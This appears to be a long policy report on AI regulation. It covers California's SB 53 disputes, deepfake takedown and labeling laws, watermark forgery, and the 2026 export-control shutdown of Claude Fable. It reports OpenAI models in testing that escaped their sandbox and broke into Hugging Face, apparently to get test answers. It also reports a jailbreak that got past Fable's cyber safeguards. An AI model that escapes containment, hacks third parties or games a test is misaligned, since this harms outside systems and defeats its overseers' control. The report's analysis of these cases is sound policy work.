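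The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or fine appears to have followed. It is unclear whether The Midas Project ever filed anything with the state. SB 53's public reporting form is for dangerous incidents, and a company can ignore its own framework without having such an incident. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the group expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

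In September The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). In May OpenAI had published a new framework, promising to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. It then released three models, among them GPT-6 Astra, without publishing those ratings. OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied, and pointed to the tests it had published under its older framework. The Midas Project replied that the older framework doesn't cover loss of control.

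The second accusation is stronger than the first because anyone can look for the ratings in OpenAI's published documents, while the February dispute depends on how to read one passage. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, has reasons to dislike OpenAI, but his evidence comes from the company's own publications, so readers can check it without trusting him. OpenAI has had to answer reporters' questions about the accusations but has not withdrawn any models over them.

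A competitor could make the same kind of accusation by reading a rival's framework closely, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Under SB 53 a company chooses its own safety rules and can owe up to $1 million for each violation, so vague rules are safer for it than specific ones. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Commercial pressure could explain that just as well as fear of SB 53.

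### Why companies may report too little

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from the closed test environment to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

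California officials decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the hack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. The law, SB 53, has four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm such as an injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

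Arnold and Llerena's reading of the law seems closer to the text than KQED's report that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the exclusion may not apply. The requirement of a higher catastrophic risk is the bigger obstacle. An earlier version of the bill would have covered more, but legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

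OpenAI described the hack anyway. Two weeks later, state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that publicly known facts suggested the company may have broken state and federal law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August, served a subpoena at the end of September, and sued OpenAI on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta cites OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The title page names California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

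Other developers could easily conclude that it is better to say nothing. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI may be trying to limit the evidence against it, or its lawyers may be exercising ordinary caution.

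The case doesn't clearly prove that honesty backfires, though. Hugging Face had detected the attack and made it public before OpenAI said anything, so silence might have made matters worse for OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar escapes within days. Companies are probably most tempted to stay silent when no outsider has noticed the incident.

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne concluded that managers tend to withhold information about the more serious cyberattacks, and to disclose attacks when investors already suspect that something has happened. They compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies hid until outsiders found out. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed a hidden attack, compared with 0.7% for a disclosed one. Part of the larger fall may have been a reaction to the concealment rather than to the attack.

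Aviation deals with the problem by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. Since 1976 NASA has collected pilots' reports of mistakes and near misses on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and it removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The system has received more than two million reports, although nobody knows how many of those pilots would have sent without the protection. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so a similar rule for AI might protect a company that reported a model escaping in a test, but not one whose model had broken into another company's computers.

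Under a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, regulators can't take enforcement action based solely on a company's report, and courts can't admit the report as evidence. Officials can still use facts they learn elsewhere. By contrast, SB 53's reporting section doesn't stop the state from using incident reports in a lawsuit.

OpenAI now wants California to require more incident reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes its proposal to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. OpenAI may sincerely think the law is too weak. A wider duty would also force competitors to reveal their own incidents, so OpenAI would no longer attract most of the attention.

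### How many reports there have been

Nobody has published a count of reports under any of these laws. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, and the state's page for Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code lists nothing filed. New York's reporting duty hasn't started, and the Commission's pages on its complaint tools include no numbers. None of the AI escapes disclosed in the summer of 2026 triggered California's law, according to The Next Web. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

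California's summary may not help much in detecting abuse of the reporting system. It will give only anonymous totals for incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. If a competitor sends a false report and the office doesn't review it, the report won't be counted.

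## Labels, watermarks and digital-replica takedowns

California officials can ignore a competitor's false incident report, but a website usually has to act on a deepfake complaint because the new laws on fake images and voices set short deadlines and large penalties.

People can misuse these laws, and the rules on labels and watermarks, in three ways. A politician can have a lawful parody removed as an illegal fake. A company can get a genuine video of its own misconduct labeled as AI-made, so fewer people believe it. And someone can put Larkfield's watermark on a scam phone message, so investigators blame Larkfield's speech model.

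### Three sets of removal rules

The Take It Down Act covers only intimate images. A broader US bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone a property right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On September 30 Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

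India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to cover AI-made audio and video. The table compares the three texts, using the version of the NO FAKES bill introduced in May.

| | Take It Down Act | NO FAKES bill | India's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Intimate images, real or AI-made | Realistic replicas of a person, and tools built to make them | Unlawful content of any kind |
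| Who can demand removal | The person shown, or their agent | The person copied, a licensee, an heir or an artist's record company | The government or a court |
| Deadline | 48 hours | As soon as feasible | Three hours |
| How the poster can object | No set procedure | Notarized counter-notice, which the host may decline to act on | Challenge the order in court |
| Penalty for a false demand | None in the Act | At least $25,000 per notice | No private notice to penalize |
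| Highest set penalty for the host | $53,088 per violation | $750,000 per work | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |

### Intimate images

A request under the Take It Down Act must include a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the person shown didn't consent, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The sender doesn't have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury or prove who they are.

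The criminal section of the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which applies to people who post intimate images of adults, exempts images that are a matter of public concern. The removal section, which applies to platforms, has no such exception. A photograph of a naked prisoner that exposes torture could therefore be legal to post and still come down after a complaint. Satire can raise the same problem. In July 2025 the comedy series *South Park* showed a realistic fake of President Trump undressing in a desert. Trump had told Congress that March, "I'm going to use that bill for myself, too." If he complained about copies on social media, each platform would have 48 hours to decide whether the scene counted as an intimate image.

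Lawyers disagree about how much a platform has to check. The Act requires removal after a "valid" request, and ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) gives two readings of that word. A request may be valid once the form is complete, or only if the image is intimate and nonconsensual. The second reading fits better with the Act's immunity for hosts, which covers removals when the unlawful publication is "apparent" from the facts. But the "apparent" condition does little to protect people whose lawful posts are removed, because US law rarely makes a website liable for deleting them.

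Enforcement so far also favors complainants. The FTC (2026) has set up a website where people can report platforms that fail to remove images. It has no matching channel for people whose lawful posts are removed, so it will learn little about false requests. The FTC's guide for businesses advises platforms to tell complainants whether they removed an image and, if not, why, but doesn't mention telling the poster. The day after the removal duty took effect, the agency sent warning letters to a dozen companies that seemed not to be complying.

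Victims have good reasons to want it this way. Cruz, the Act's sponsor, told the Senate about a schoolgirl whose classmate had used AI to make a fake explicit picture of her (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Requests*, 2024). Her parents reported it to the social media company without success. In the X experiment, the company ignored all 25 complaints made under its own nudity policy, which suggests that such failures were common. A counter-notice like the one in copyright law would also let some abusers get the picture restored unless the victim sued.

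The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which opposed the Act, accepts that victims need help but argues that the deadline will make platforms rely on automated filters, which often mistake news and commentary for illegal content. Penalizing knowingly false requests would address part of this objection without delaying honest requests. But the penalty would have to exclude honest mistakes, or a frightened teenager might not complain at all.

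### Voices and faces

Performers have had no federal right over imitations of their voices. In April 2023, a song with AI imitations of Drake and the Weeknd spread across streaming services, and Universal Music got it off YouTube through a copyright claim over a short sample in the recording. Without that sample, the song would have been harder to remove. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, collected more than 16,000 signatures for the NO FAKES Act, which TikTok and YouTube also support. The bill's sponsors also want to stop scammers from cloning people's voices, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

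As written, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) protects critics better than the Take It Down Act. It exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless they depict sexually explicit conduct. The sender of a notice must state a good-faith belief that no exemption applies, and failing to consider in good faith whether one does counts as a knowing lie. Copyright law doesn't penalize careless senders this way. Under NO FAKES, a contractor who sent 100 notices without looking at the material could owe $2.5 million.

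The penalty may still be too small to deter a deliberate liar. In the earlier example, Corvane expected to gain $12,000 from a false notice, after allowing for the chance that it failed. With a $25,000 penalty, lying would remain profitable until the chance of punishment reached about 48%. The penalty would be higher if Larkfield could prove larger losses, and the winner could also recover legal fees.

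The bill gives posters a much weaker position than complainants. A counter-notice must include a physical signature witnessed in person by a notary, an address and a sworn explanation of why the material is lawful. The host can still decline to restore the material, and must wait at least 14 days before restoring it. A poster who misrepresents the facts faces the same $25,000 penalty as a dishonest complainant. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, calls the system "unworkable" for creators and expects platforms to remove too much.

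The penalties for hosts make that likely. A host that has tried in good faith to comply would owe $25,000 for leaving up one illegal replica. If it reasonably believed that the material wasn't a digital replica, it would owe only the actual damages. That reduction doesn't clearly cover a host that recognized a replica but believed it was satire, a mistake that a careful host might make about a political parody. By the removal calculation described earlier, the host would save money by deleting a video worth $1 to it if the satire defense had more than one chance in 25,000 of failing.

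Large platforms would also have to block later uploads that match the removed file, so one successful false notice could keep a video off a platform. Under the bill's terms, labeling a parody as AI-made would not give its maker a defense.

A competitor could also use the bill against a product. App stores can receive notices against tools "primarily designed" to copy specific people. Suppose Corvane has licensed a well-known actor's voice. It could tell an app store that Larkfield's speech model exists mainly to imitate her. A general speech model shouldn't meet that definition, but the app store would have to decide, and it would gain little from siding with Larkfield.

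The bill would also make it easier to identify an anonymous critic. Anyone who has sent a proper notice could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to name the poster. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order, without a judge first considering whether the post is satire. Copyright law has allowed similar subpoenas since 1998. In 2020 an anonymous Twitter user, @CallMeMoneyBags, posted photographs with comments mocking the billionaire Brian Sheth. A little-known company called Bayside Advisory claimed copyright in the photographs and obtained a subpoena for the user's name. Twitter refused to comply, though a smaller platform might have handed over the name. A federal judge threw out the subpoena in 2022, partly because the posts were probably fair use.

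The bill's rules on legal fees would also favor plaintiffs. A plaintiff who wins always recovers reasonable fees, but a defendant who wins recovers them only if the judge finds that the suit wasn't brought in good faith. A blogger with a sound parody defense could win and still owe large legal fees.

The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act protects some researchers better than others. It adds an exclusion for libraries, archives and accredited nonprofit educational institutions, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). A university team that cloned a voice to test a fraud detector would probably qualify. An independent tester would have to rely on the exemption for scholarship, and might have to argue in court that it applies.

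Several senators in both parties said in committee that the bill needed more work on free speech. When Cruz blocked it, he asked whether it could cover satire from sites like *The Onion* or the AI-made videos that Trump shares. The exemptions should protect most of these if a case reaches a judge. But a host must decide long before then, and the bill gives it more reason to remove a parody than to leave it up. Congress could fix much of this, and still let performers sue, by applying only the reduced penalty when hosts leave up material that can reasonably be called satire and by requiring them to restore material after a valid counter-notice.

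### India's three-hour rule

India's amendments cut the time platforms have to obey a removal order from 36 hours to three, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). The order must come from the government or a court. In Dara's 2011 test, a private letter got companies to remove lawful pages, but in 2015 India's Supreme Court ruled that platforms need act only on official orders. This makes the rule harder for a business rival like Corvane to exploit, because it would first have to persuade an official or a judge.

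Blocks and takedown orders can suppress criticism of officials. In February 2025 the Indian government blocked the website of the Tamil magazine *Vikatan* after it published a cartoon of Prime Minister Narendra Modi in chains beside Donald Trump. A court lifted the block the next month on condition that the magazine temporarily took down the cartoon. That September, the Patna High Court ordered the opposition Congress party to stop circulating an AI-made video in which Modi's late mother scolds him. The video is a harder case because his mother was not a politician and could not answer for herself, but the joke was aimed at Modi.

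Both disputes began before the three-hour rule, so they aren't evidence of its effects, but they show what kind of speech official orders already covered when platforms had more time. Three hours is hardly enough for a platform to ask a lawyer whether an order is valid, and a court challenge takes much longer, so platforms will normally remove the material first.

Indian courts also issue removal orders for celebrities, often before hearing from the people who posted the material. Judges sometimes refuse. In 2024 the Delhi High Court protected the actor Jackie Shroff against unauthorized merchandise and a chatbot, but declined to take down a YouTuber's humorous video about him without hearing from its creator first. A host with a three-hour deadline can't weigh each case that carefully.

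The rules also require platforms to warn users that violations can lead to "disclosure of identity to victims". Disclosure could help a woman find out who is making fake nudes of her, but it could also help someone posing as a victim identify an anonymous critic if the platform doesn't check carefully who is asking.

### Genuine material labeled as AI-made

A false AI label can cast doubt on a real picture even though it leaves the picture online. In the spring of 2024, Meta began putting "Made with AI" on Instagram posts, partly by reading hidden marks that editing software adds to files. Photographers, including the former White House photographer Pete Souza, complained that the label appeared on real pictures after minor edits. Meta changed it to "AI info" that July. Nobody was trying to discredit Souza, but a false label would have the same effect on a picture that somebody did want to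 discredit.

Experiments suggest that wrongly labeling content as AI-generated does moderate harm. In a 2024 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even if the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision. The experiments measured what people said they would share, and used short headlines that readers had little reason to care about. People might react differently to a video of a police beating, where it matters much more whether the content is real.

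Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when only some false headlines carried warnings, people were more inclined to believe the false ones without warnings. Incomplete labeling of AI images could similarly make an unlabeled fake look genuine. Regulators therefore have a reason to want nearly all AI images labeled, and platforms that try to comply will make more mistakes.

Software that guesses whether something is AI-made can be badly wrong about particular groups' work. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 language-test essays by non-native English speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61% as AI-written. Detectors have changed since then, but the study shows how an overall accuracy figure can hide many false accusations against one group.

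India requires platforms with more than five million users to ask whether an upload is AI-made, use technical measures to check the answer, and show a notice if it is. A platform that knowingly lets unlabeled fakes through fails its legal duties, but Hogan Lovells lists no penalty for labeling a genuine video by mistake. Platforms are therefore likely to over-label, for the same reason that hosts over-remove. Someone who wanted to discredit a real video would only need to raise enough doubt, for instance by organizing many reports that it was fake.

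A person shown in a real video may be able to discredit it without the platform's help, by calling it fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get when people know that convincing fakes exist. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation and either stressed that nobody can know what is true or accused opponents of an attack.

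Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party. They worked better than an apology or silence. They worked against written reports but had little effect when participants saw a video of the politician. The denials didn't lower people's general trust in the media.

The reassuring result for video may not last. The experiments predate cheap apps that make convincing video, and people who now see fakes every day may find the excuse more believable. The experiments also didn't test the effect of an official-looking "AI-generated" label on the video, which would support the lie. Together with Altay and Gilardi's results, the experiments suggest that a false label is most useful to someone who is already denying the evidence.

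People do use the excuse that a recording is a deepfake. In 2023 a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu said that recordings in which he seemed to accuse his own party of corruption were fabricated. Independent specialists who examined two clips for the news site Rest of World judged one authentic and were less sure about the other. The same year, Tesla's lawyers, defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash, told a California court that they couldn't vouch for recordings of Elon Musk's statements because he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to testify about the statements. A court can question the speaker under oath, but a blogger with a leaked recording can't.

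### Forged marks

Watermarks and signed credentials could solve both problems by showing which files are fake and letting photographers prove that theirs are real, but they are useful only if outsiders can't counterfeit them.

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich reported that they could forge leading text watermarks for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. They attacked published designs running on open-weight models, so the rate may not hold for a company's secret system. But it is high enough that a watermark alone shouldn't count as proof of who made a text. A later study that included the same three researchers found that forged text contains statistical traces that a developer can look for if the passage is long enough, though a few sentences of abuse might be too short.

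With signed credentials, a camera or program signs each record with a secret digital key, so a forger has to obtain a valid signature. In September 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and canceled the certificates it had issued. Nikon could respond because somebody had published the flaw, which a person trying to pass off a fake as real would have kept secret.

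A forged mark could damage Larkfield's business. A hospital that found Larkfield's mark on a fraudulent recording of one of its doctors would probably suspend its contract with Larkfield before asking an expert. Corvane, or anyone else with a grudge, could also send the recording to a regulator with a complaint that looked sincere. The regulator might blame Larkfield for failing to prevent the fraud, and Larkfield would have to prove that its model hadn't produced the file.

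Marking laws focus mainly on missing marks rather than forged ones. California's AI Transparency Act, which covers image, video and audio systems with more than a million monthly users, requires a hidden mark that is permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. It fines providers $5,000 per violation per day but sets no separate penalty for copying another firm's mark. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires marking methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. A regulator could read "reliable" as requiring some resistance to forgery, but the article doesn't mention forgery. China's labeling rules, by contrast, forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. American and European victims of forgery would have to rely on general law, such as fraud, trademark or defamation, and would first have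 to find the forger.

California's law also gives incumbents that license their models a pretext for cutting off competitors. A provider must revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if it knows the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer add the required marks. Suppose a startup builds a product on Corvane's model and begins to take Corvane's customers. Corvane could revoke the startup's license on a weak suspicion that it had disabled the marks, and describe the decision as compliance. The law requires actual knowledge, so the startup might win a lawsuit, but its product would be offline in the meantime.

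Good records are probably the best defense against a forged mark. California requires each mark to include the time of creation and a unique identifier, so a company that logs what its system produces can check whether the system made a given file. Such logs reduce users' privacy, though a company could store a short fingerprint of each file instead of the file itself. Most of Larkfield's users run its model on their own computers, so Larkfield has no record of what they make and can't show that a recording carrying its mark came from somewhere else.

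## Restrictions on AI models, including the 2026 Claude Fable shutdown

An order against an AI model can cut off all of its customers at once. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to shut down a widely used commercial AI model for the first time. It acted after a warning from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in the model's developer, Anthropic, and also sells its own AI models.

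### The shutdown, day by day

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. It gave Mythos only to selected organizations, including Amazon and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software before attackers found the same flaws. Officials approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. It also cites a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before the next release.

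That release came on Tuesday, June 9, when Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its selected partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Within two days, Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable that got past some of those safeguards. Fable then identified flaws in software and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

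On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

The two sides give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and wouldn't say what the threat was. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things.

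At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night about the letter's effect, Lutnick said it was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

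Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what standard he had applied. Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1 after about 19 days offline, during which Anthropic's older models kept working.

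Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

### Was Amazon's warning strategic?

No published account shows that Amazon or any of the other callers meant to harm a competitor. Several details make it unlikely in Amazon's case. Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw first, and Jassy raised it on a call scheduled for another purpose. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon says governments often seek its advice on security risks.

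Most of these details come from people close to Amazon, who have a reason to make the company look good, and the accounts conflict on whether officials asked for Amazon's view or Jassy volunteered it. Amazon's financial interests are easier to check. It owns part of Anthropic, supplies the chips Anthropic uses and sells Claude through its cloud service, so it stood to lose a lot if the shutdown damaged Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

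The five other companies may have had different interests, but their names aren't public. At Anthropic's August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, 19 days of sales come to about $3.4 billion. If one of the five was a direct competitor with no stake in Anthropic, winning 1% of those sales would have brought it about $34 million. That probably overstates the opportunity, because customers could still use other Claude models. The six companies might also have given warnings simply because they were worried.

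The strongest criticism is that the flaw was not very serious. Anthropic repeated Amazon's demonstration of how to exploit the single software flaw, using other models, and every model it tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that people defending software need every day. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

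Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and it chose Moussouris to review the report. She thought she was the only outside expert who had read it, so the other signatories were mostly relying on their general knowledge. The government could have answered them with evidence. An official said it had run its own tests but didn't say whether it ran them before sending the letter, and the government doesn't appear to have published any results.

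Officials told Axios they treated Anthropic differently because no other model was as capable as Mythos, so a weakness in its safeguards could release more dangerous abilities. The general principle is sensible, but if weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, the report didn't show that anyone had reached those abilities. Fable also wasn't unusually easy to trick. OpenAI received no such order, even though CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that in April the UK's AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a method that unlocked a wide range of forbidden requests on GPT-5.5.

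The government may have had other evidence. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, but Semafor couldn't establish why. Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned this suspicion to it. Evidence about the final repair is also mixed. Anthropic says the government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as insufficient. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap.

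The researchers had found a real way around the safeguards, and Anthropic blocked it, so Amazon's warning was not knowingly false. If Amazon did have a competitive motive, this would be an example of an accurate claim made to hurt a competitor.

The officials' motives are more open to question than Amazon's. They had been fighting Anthropic for months over a Pentagon contract, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, denied that the order was connected to that dispute and said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served in the same administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Such hostility would help a company that wanted to harm a competitor,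 because officials who already distrust the competitor need less persuading.

After Moussouris questioned the order, the administration began calling her a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

### Why one letter had such a large effect

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. Commerce has often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Those restrictions usually apply to particular customers, and the rest of the company's business continues.

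The Anthropic letter was much broader. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country, without explaining which military uses it had in mind. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of the flaw.

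The "deemed export" rule turned a restriction on foreigners into a worldwide shutdown. The rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. A chip company can comply by keeping a few engineers away from a design, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and didn't know their nationalities. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that such controls might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

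It isn't clear that the rule applies to a chatbot. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a person who types a question into Fable never receives the model's parameters or source code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover it.

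The government could reply in two ways. It could argue that some of Fable's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyberweapons. Rozenshtein thinks this gives the order an arguable legal basis, though a weaker one for a ban on all foreign use. It could also argue that a competitor with access can copy a model through distillation, so access amounts to release. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese labs do this, and those warnings could help the government defend the order. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

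Anthropic could have kept the models online and argued about the law, but Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties. It faced a choice like that of a web host that receives a doubtful copyright notice, except that a host knows what the poster must do to have the material restored. The House members had to ask Lutnick what criteria must be met to end the restriction and who would decide.

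Days before the letter, Amodei had called for giving the government the power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." After the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power if Congress set out a fair and transparent process.

### A scale for judging safeguard flaws

Companies and officials had no common scale for how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards was. In June, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's published draft defines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks, or ways of prompting a model to ignore its safeguards. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

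Assessors score the flaw on four measures and add up the scores:

| Measure | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do much more than existing tools allow |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many tasks or targets |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily obtain the technique |

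If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the flaw gets CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Tricking a model into finding Log4Shell today would score zero because ordinary scanning tools already detect it, but it would have scored high before anyone knew of the vulnerability.

Going by Anthropic's test results, the flaw Amazon reported would also score at or near zero, since weaker models could do the same things. The scale would have given officials a reason not to shut Fable down if they trusted those results. Having to trust them is a weakness, because the draft doesn't appoint an independent body to do the scoring. The companies writing the draft also make some of the models officials will judge, although Anthropic has invited others to join.

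A competitor might be able to make a rival's flaw score higher on the scale by publishing it. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, while one that is already public gets the full score. Assessors may also raise the final level for reasons not on Anthropic's list, but they can never lower it. This protects the public if the scoring misses a danger, but it also makes it easier for an assessor who dislikes a company to exaggerate a flaw.

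CNAS, a Washington research organization, proposed that CAISI and the NSA handle such reports themselves. The two agencies would reproduce each reported flaw and test it on other companies' models before choosing a response. In the Fable case, those tests would have addressed the main dispute before anyone lost access.

### Government review before release

On June 2, ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models. The order states that its testing section does not authorize a mandatory license for releasing AI models. After the Fable letter, companies had reason to doubt that they could refuse the testing.

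OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26. At the government's request, it instead offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government approved a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The left-leaning center and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation both concluded that the "voluntary" program was a licensing system in practice. The foundation had predicted this when Trump signed the order, according to its *What Should Be Done* (2026).

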